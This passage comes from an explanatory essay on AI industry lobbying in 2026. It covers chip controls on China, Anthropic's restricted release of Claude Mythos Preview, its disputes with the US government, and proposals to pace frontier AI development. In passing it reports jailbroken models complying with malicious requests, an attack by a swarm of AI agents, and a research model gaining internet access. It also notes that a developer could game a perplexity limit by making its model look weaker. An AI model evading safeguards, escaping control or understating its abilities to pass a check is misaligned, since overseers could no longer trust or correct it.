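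Anthropic says Chinese models have stayed close because of loopholes. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, more than the $1 billion Amodei thought traders could hide. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal at the time.

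This explanation can fit almost any result, because anyone who accepts it can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame holes in the controls if the models keep up. The November rule offers a better test. If the government enforces it and the gap still does not widen over the next couple of years, chips matter less than Anthropic believes.

### Superintelligence or adoption

The China argument is most urgent if Beijing is racing to build superintelligence first. But the aim that both Altman and Lehane cite, leading the world in AI by 2030, could mean many things. Anthropic, which has good reason to stress the threat, describes China's "AI+" initiative as an effort to use AI throughout the economy and the state. It also emphasises "embodied intelligence", AI that controls robots and other machines. Beijing's decision to hold back H200 imports also suggests that it is not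 racing to superintelligence. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest within a few years would probably have let its companies buy the chips.

China still poses risks. Its laboratories are trying to build frontier models whatever the state's priorities are, and its army already buys commercial AI models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Adopting AI can be dangerous even when the technology is not the most advanced. Anthropic's main example of AI-enabled repression is Xinjiang, where the security services combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, using technology far behind today's frontier. An American lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore do little for people who live under such a system, though it could matter a great deal in a contest over cyberweapons, where the first side to find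 a weakness has the advantage.

### The case for the requests, whoever makes them

There is good evidence that the rivalry with China is real, even if companies can profit from invoking it. China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled AI laboratories near the frontier. Its government censors its citizens, hacks foreign companies and public agencies, and can compel its own companies to hand over data. Chinese observers also see a contest. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

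American politicians with no stake in AI companies also accept the premise. At the hearing with Huang, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said there would be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development at home and accused Huang of putting profit before security. Yet she said she had not met any American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Export controls on chips also began before ChatGPT made AI companies a major force in Washington.

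People who mainly fear losing control of AI have a further reason to support chip controls. A close race tempts companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government centre's test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Someone who thinks Anthropic should never have been founded could still want to keep chips from the companies behind such models.

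The contest with China is a strong reason for chip controls, which directly hold back a rival, but a much weaker reason for the other requests. Free training data and relief from state laws would help American developers without slowing Chinese ones. More power plants may be a good idea, but the contest is not a reason to make taxpayers, rather than AI companies, pay for them.

Even chip controls would make AI safer only if American companies used the resulting lead to be more careful. A two-year lead over China would leave the top American developers as close to one another as before, so they would be just as tempted to hurry unless they agreed to slow down or the government made them.

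## Claude Mythos Preview and who decides on access to a dangerous model

Chip controls affect which countries can build powerful AI. In 2026 Anthropic, and then the US government, also decided who could use existing powerful models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, judged it too dangerous for general release and gave about 50 organisations access. In June it released a related model to the public with added safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access.

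### GPT-2, the first well-known model withheld as dangerous

OpenAI had tried something similar in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the model. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the authors.

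In May, OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time while selected partners studied the largest. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and also held back its large versions, as OpenAI noted in a follow-up.

Nine months after first announcing GPT-2, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's caution is unlikely to explain why it saw so little misuse, because larger models from other developers had been public for some time. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth misusing on a large scale. OpenAI expected the risk to grow as such models improved, so GPT-2 is poor evidence about stronger models.

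### Who got Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic feared a more specific harm from Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), it reported that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, security flaws that a program's own developers do not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

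Anthropic expected other developers, including less careful ones, to have similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were all to use the model for defence and share what they learned where they could.

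Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, provided they met its security requirements.

In the announcement, Anthropic also called the model's abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". It later cited those abilities when it argued for mandatory tests.

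### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

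Mozilla used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to search the code of its Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found this way. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. According to Mozilla, an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, but such researchers are scarce and slow, and a model that matches them can do the same work at a lower cost.

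Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, was much less impressed. He had expected a long list of problems, but the report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and his team accepted one, of low severity. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing".

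Stenberg acknowledged that earlier tools had removed the easier bugs and that he was judging the model on a single project. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities, one of them serious. He did not say how they were found, but if they were already in the code in May, the Mythos scan missed them.

Anthropic's own figures cover more projects. An update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical in severity. The reviewers, mostly independent security firms, found that 90.6% of the flaws were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. Repairs were much slower than discovery. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. They had patched 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

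The defenders' head start was short. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and that it was already generally available. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from its user. Mythos may have kept a modest lead. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second, harder simulation.

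Anthropic was therefore right that others would soon catch up. But serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch, so three weeks left time for little more than one round of repairs.

### Whether the danger was an advertisement

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI, and argues that calling itself the responsible developer is both a moral claim and a competitive advantage. It also argues that Amodei's proposed remedies were too mild for someone who thought civilisation might be a year or two from disaster.

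Mythos Preview shows that a warning can be good advertising because it is accurate. Mozilla's 271 repairs probably did more for Anthropic's reputation than an essay could, and the free credits let some of the world's largest software buyers see the results in their own code. Stenberg's experience is evidence against the more extreme press coverage, but he also wrote that all modern AI models are now good at finding security flaws. That supports Anthropic's broader warning but weakens its suggestion that Mythos was exceptional.

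The claim that the model was too dangerous to release is harder to judge. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public (Nolan, 2026). AWS (2026) described Fable 5 as offering "Mythos-level capabilities" to all customers. Fable 5 had classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, while a version without them, Mythos 5, went only to selected customers. Anthropic's engineers may have improved the safeguards enough in those 18 days. Competition from GPT-5.5 may also have changed how much risk the company would accept, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each factor contributed.

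Withholding the model cost Anthropic two months of general sales of its best product while OpenAI was selling a comparable one. But Anthropic was also introducing Mythos to customers who would later pay two and a half times the price of Fable 5 for it, going by the prices in *Behold Mythos!*. The decision is therefore a weaker costly signal than withholding the first Claude in 2022, which brought Anthropic no such customers.

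### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense before announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. In February 2026, the department demanded permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department set the terms.

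When Anthropic refused, the department ended its $200 million contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would have forced military contractors to cut ties with it. OpenAI rushed to make its own deal with the department, without the limits Anthropic had wanted.

Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, blocked most of the measures that month. She wrote that the government was punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to a contract dispute, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington refused to lift a related designation under a procurement law, because it did not want to make the military keep "an unwanted vendor" during a war. Lin ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal. The department announced in September that it had stopped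 using Anthropic's products anyway.

The department had a reasonable argument about its own purchases, because voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. But a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, and the department went further by trying to drive away Anthropic's other customers. Restricting a new technology to lawful uses is also a weak limit. The law may permit much of the surveillance Amodei fears, because that surveillance would draw on widely available information.

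Anthropic's limits gave it less control than the dispute might suggest. In a June interview, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people according to Amnesty International. He also said that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

The department's position was also inconsistent. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working on offensive cyber operations inside the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that was trying to blacklist Anthropic. Goldstein writes that Mythos Preview had created "the most powerful cyber weapon in history", which is stronger language than Anthropic used in its announcement.

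### The Commerce Department order

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

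According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, Anthropic said the government was worried about reported "jailbreaks", methods of getting around a model's safety controls. The company called the order a misunderstanding. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes its warning that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That may well be true, since developers have trouble preventing every jailbreak, but it is an awkward argument from a company that had recently withheld a model for lack of adequate safeguards.

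The legal basis for the restriction was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict access for foreigners from all countries. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but only if the technology itself is "released". Fable users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code.

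Commerce's best reply would be that foreign developers with access to a model can copy it through distillation. Anthropic had been warning Washington about this, so its own lobbying gave the government an argument for cutting off Anthropic's customers.

Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

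The order could have been further retaliation, since it came less than three months after Lin's first ruling. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, which suggests a wider concern about powerful models. Anthropic, however, received an order that took effect immediately rather than a request.

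### Company control and government control

By choosing its partners, Anthropic decided whose software would be inspected first. Starting with large software makers made sense, because everyone who uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's fixes. Smaller projects had to wait. Stenberg signed a contract for access through the Linux Foundation, heard nothing for weeks and finally got a report that someone else had produced.

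Anthropic also accumulated a long list of unrepaired flaws in software that governments, banks and its own competitors use, which is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. If the reports about the National Security Agency are right, the company was running a defensive programme while its engineers helped with attacks, and outsiders had to trust it to keep the two separate. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. By October it had instead expanded its own system, with three levels of access for security professionals who apply and qualify.

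A government has a better claim to make such decisions, because voters can remove it and courts can overrule it. Those checks had little effect in June. Commerce sent its letter confidentially, and the public learned the wording from the press. Another company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left the legal question open and means officials could use the same method again.

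In the two disputes, the Defense Department wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude, while the Commerce Department wanted more limits on other people's use. There is no sign that the departments coordinated, but if both had succeeded, the state would have had Anthropic's best models on its own terms and controlled who else could use them. Amodei had warned that elected governments might use AI to entrench themselves, which this arrangement would make easier. His argument that AI is decisive for national security also gives officials a reason to want such an arrangement.

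### What Anthropic gained and lost

Anthropic lost the defence contract, two months of general sales of a Mythos-class model and nearly three weeks of sales of Fable 5. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars because of the defence dispute. In return, Anthropic gained about 200 organisations as users of its most powerful model, public praise from some of them, and a strong example to use in arguing for regulation. The losses did not prevent a record share sale in November.

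Refusing the Defense Department is better evidence of Anthropic's conviction than withholding Mythos. The refusal did not obviously bring in enough new customers to make up for the contract, and the company could not know how far the government would go in response. But it is evidence of a belief about surveillance and weapons, which Anthropic could have held without thinking that AI might end humanity.

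The June order may have done more lasting damage abroad. Foreign businesses that had started to rely on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a letter to its American supplier, so they now have a reason to keep a non-American model as a backup.

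## The 2026 calls to slow down and the request for antitrust relief

Until the summer of 2026, AI leaders had mostly cited existential stakes to justify building larger models, keeping chips from China or deciding who could use a dangerous system. Between July and December, some of them cited the same dangers as a reason to improve the most capable models more slowly. They called this "pacing the frontier" and distinguished it from stopping. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, the law against cartels and monopolies, so AI companies also went to Washington with a new request about an agreed slowdown.

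### From the employees' letter to the White House

The first public call came from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. By 29 July, more than 1,200 of them had signed a letter asking for the government's help with a slowdown plan, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress would then no longer depend on how fast people can work, and they wanted a way to slow it down worldwide that outsiders could verify.

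Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after it appeared. Endorsing it required little of them, because the letter asked the government to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask any company to begin one.

Jacob Coxon drew far more attention when he resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September and warned of human extinction. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, described a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" that week.

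Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, 12 September. Berkowitz thought it was not necessarily a reply to Coxon. Amodei said he wrote it because of the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents and because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. He attributed the faster progress mainly to AI helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

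He also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his view, studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers could learn much more from current models. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety.

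His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
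2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but Berkowitz mentioned no commitment from him. Berkowitz also noted that Anthropic rents a lot of data centre capacity from Musk's company.

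President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. On 29 September he instead brought the heads of the industry to the White House for an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that six companies signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

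In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president had accepted some of the checks Amodei wanted, but not the slower pace they were meant to support. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, a small start on his third step.

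### What the companies did and what they asked for

On 30 November, Amodei published the second part of his essay, and Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. By then each company had made some commitments of its own and proposed much larger ones for the whole industry.

| | Did or promised alone | Asked of competitors or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Access for embedded evaluators | The same duty for competitors, common limits on progress, mandatory testing, chip controls |
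| OpenAI, September | Access for outside evaluators, safety cases before major training runs | A federal framework with consistent safety requirements |
| Anthropic, November | A training delay of at least six weeks, a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research, a pause in general releases until misuse filters improve | A law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a longer waiting period and a power to block training |
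| OpenAI, November | A statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | An agreement among developers on how far AI may exceed human ability |

The evaluators matter because nobody will slow down in return for a promise they cannot check. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. He had earlier described their role as verifying and reporting, which leaves the company to decide whether to continue or stop.

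A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. Altman said OpenAI now writes one before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports his explanation that older safety policies mainly covered the release of finished models and missed what happens during development. The new practice closes that gap, which matters because a model can escape control or attack other systems before any customer has used it.

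OpenAI's requests to lawmakers also went further than its promises. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Lehane asked for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment that would apply to OpenAI as well as its competitors. The Next Web noted that this was close to the system the EU had just agreed to scale back. In 2022, OpenAI had lobbied the EU for lighter requirements.

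Anthropic's November commitments were the most specific. Amodei said the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a new model, until January so staff could improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

The 14-day wait is a shorter version of what he wanted from Congress. Under his proposal, a company with a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. He called this a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has for years used AI for routine work such as writing code to filter data, and he did not propose to forbid that. But he thought it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor, which would build another, with no human understanding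 of the process. He wanted a rule that drew a line somewhere between these two cases.

He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its commercial release. His June proposal had covered only releases.

### Who asked for antitrust relief

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harm to competition. Agreements to restrict output are usually illegal per se. Two companies that agreed not to train a better model until a certain date could argue that they were protecting the public, but a court might see them as a cartel withholding a better product.

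Press reports often describe one request from the whole industry, but the companies said different things.

In a policy statement before 2026, Anthropic asked regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws", which is a request for clarity under existing law. In September, Amodei wrote in his outline of the second step that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Constantin described this as asking Washington for an antitrust waiver. That is a natural interpretation, but Amodei does not specify in the outline whether the support should be a waiver, guidance or a law.

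*OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law. In a post on 14 September, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before it started work, and he welcomed federal rules.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could pursue a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. The industry's lobbying that quarter also covered antitrust, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

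The legal worry was real. On 21 September, nine days after Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies, including Musk's AI business SpaceXAI, of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit concerned possible harm to paying subscribers. It may fail, since executives can publicly agree that a slowdown would be wise without making a deal to carry it out. But it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives from discussing training schedules with competitors.

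The government could reduce that risk without granting a broad exemption. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that follow set conditions. It also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Neither agency would need a new law to issue it.

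Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share a method of testing for dangerous behaviour. It is less clear that it would protect an agreement to delay new models, because the delay itself restricts competition. Another Lawfare article therefore treats a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the antitrust problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether an agreed slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. One answer it suggested was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

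Amodei's November proposal would have Congress require every frontier developer to observe a waiting period. If Congress passed it, the proposal would avoid much of the difficulty that his September plan created, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

### "Slow down without asking for anything"

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, objected that companies can slow down without asking the government for anything. He was right about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, not a company's own decision to delay a model. Altman said nearly the same when he declined to wait for an exemption.

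The companies have also shown that they can slow down. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The usual reply is that if one company pauses, another takes the lead. If the leading American developers are only a few months apart, a company that stopped for a year would delay a dangerous model by those few months at most. A competitor, perhaps a less careful one, would then build it. Anthropic used this argument in February when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. Lawfare also quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the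 frontier verifiably did so too.

This reply justifies asking for an antitrust exemption for a long pause but not for a short one, because a company that is three months ahead can pause for almost three months and still lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Anthropic was therefore better placed than anyone to slow down alone and had less need of an exemption.

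A conditional offer is also hard to act on, because nobody starts if every developer waits for the others. Each could publish the exact conditions under which it would pause, and the rest could respond in public, but a plaintiff might call the exchange an agreement. Sacks's objection doesn't address this problem.

### Whether the exemption is a ruse

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, in the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but proposed a structure for safety talks until Washington had what they considered real leadership. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

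The companies could profit from an agreed slowdown. Training the next model is one of their largest costs, and customers might go on paying the same price for the current one. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure companies that feared falling behind, but a critic of cartels would worry about an arrangement that lets every large firm do less and keep its position.

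The charge that leading AI companies are trying to shut out competitors is less convincing against the slowdown itself, because smaller companies that did not slow down would catch up. Anthropic says it tries to design its proposals to slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. The charge is more convincing if the leaders persuade the government to impose the same limits on newcomers, or if limits on frontier development also prevent anyone from publishing the weights of a powerful model.

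Much therefore depends on how broad the exemption is. A narrow one might cover only safety standards and training limits, require officials to attend the discussions and expire after a year or two. A broad one could also protect talks about prices, customers and release dates, which would do nothing for safety. If Law360 is right that the companies wanted a broad exemption, Hanley and Rao had good reason to be suspicious, whatever Amodei and Altman believed about the danger.

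Karpf made a different objection, which would apply even if everyone were sincere. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and was willing to accept that the concern was genuine. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and he did not think such a company, or its industry, should set its own pace. Amodei's request for a law in November and his support for outside evaluators partly meet this objection, although Anthropic still decides what to do with the evaluators' findings.

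### A six-week delay worth two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", asked how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave the group's estimate that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thought the model behind this figure slightly underestimated this effect.

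The gap between six weeks and three days probably comes from research continuing in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better training methods, so the next model starts later but is trained more effectively. Competitors also continue their own work during that time.

Lifland had a higher opinion of the waiting period. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, he expected this to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are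 medians with wide uncertainty.

The six-week delay could be useful even if it postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days. Amodei wanted time for security and alignment work, and six weeks of that work on a single model could help. Anthropic arguably never presented the delay mainly as a way to postpone dangerous AI. But Amodei also wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and two or three days is a tiny fraction of that.

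Sacks thought the companies did not need the government, but Lifland's figures suggest that modest steps by one company achieve little. Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with Beijing. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland's plan risks using up some of the lead on talks that fail, but Amodei's plan also needs an agreement with China if a year or two of extra work is not enough.

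### Perplexity or a waiting period

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise these limits over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Such limits require a way to measure AI progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity.

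Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers take the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, and calculate:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*)

If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

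Perplexity has practical advantages. It is a single number, testers can calculate it during training, and under the scaling laws it falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power. A limit on perplexity would therefore work much like a limit on the scale of pretraining.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, can make the model much better at finding security flaws, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that reached the perplexity limit could use its computing power for reinforcement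 learning instead. It could also make its model look weaker than it is by deliberately worsening its prediction score, which is easier than improving it.

Amodei's proposals focus on what a model can do and what the company does with it. Along with the waiting period, he favours blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. This addresses the danger more directly, but someone has to judge which capabilities matter and which safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic's own biology tests had proved ambiguous. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid such disputed judgements, though he would rather leave them to the government than to the companies. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, including experiments with reinforcement learning.

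The perplexity limit and the waiting period would also burden different companies. A perplexity limit would first stop the company whose models predict text best, usually one with very large pretraining runs, and would leave more room for a company whose strength is reinforcement learning. The waiting period would burden companies that have the most capable models and use them heavily in research. Anthropic may be the clearest example, since by Mowshowitz's account it is counting on AI to help build better AI. That makes it harder to argue that Anthropic designed the waiting period to hurt its competitors. However, Anthropic has accepted a wait of 14 days while its competitors remain free to continue, and the wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only when the law bound them too.

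## A dangerous rival as an argument in other industries: the missile gap, AT&T and Facebook

AI companies ask for money or gentler antitrust treatment on the grounds that a dangerous rival might win, and others made the same argument before them. In the late 1950s American generals, senators and arms makers warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, argued that breaking it up would weaken national defence. Facebook argued that breaking it up would help Chinese companies. The rival was real in each case, but it was doubtful how strong it was or whether granting the request would do anything about it.

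### The Gaither report

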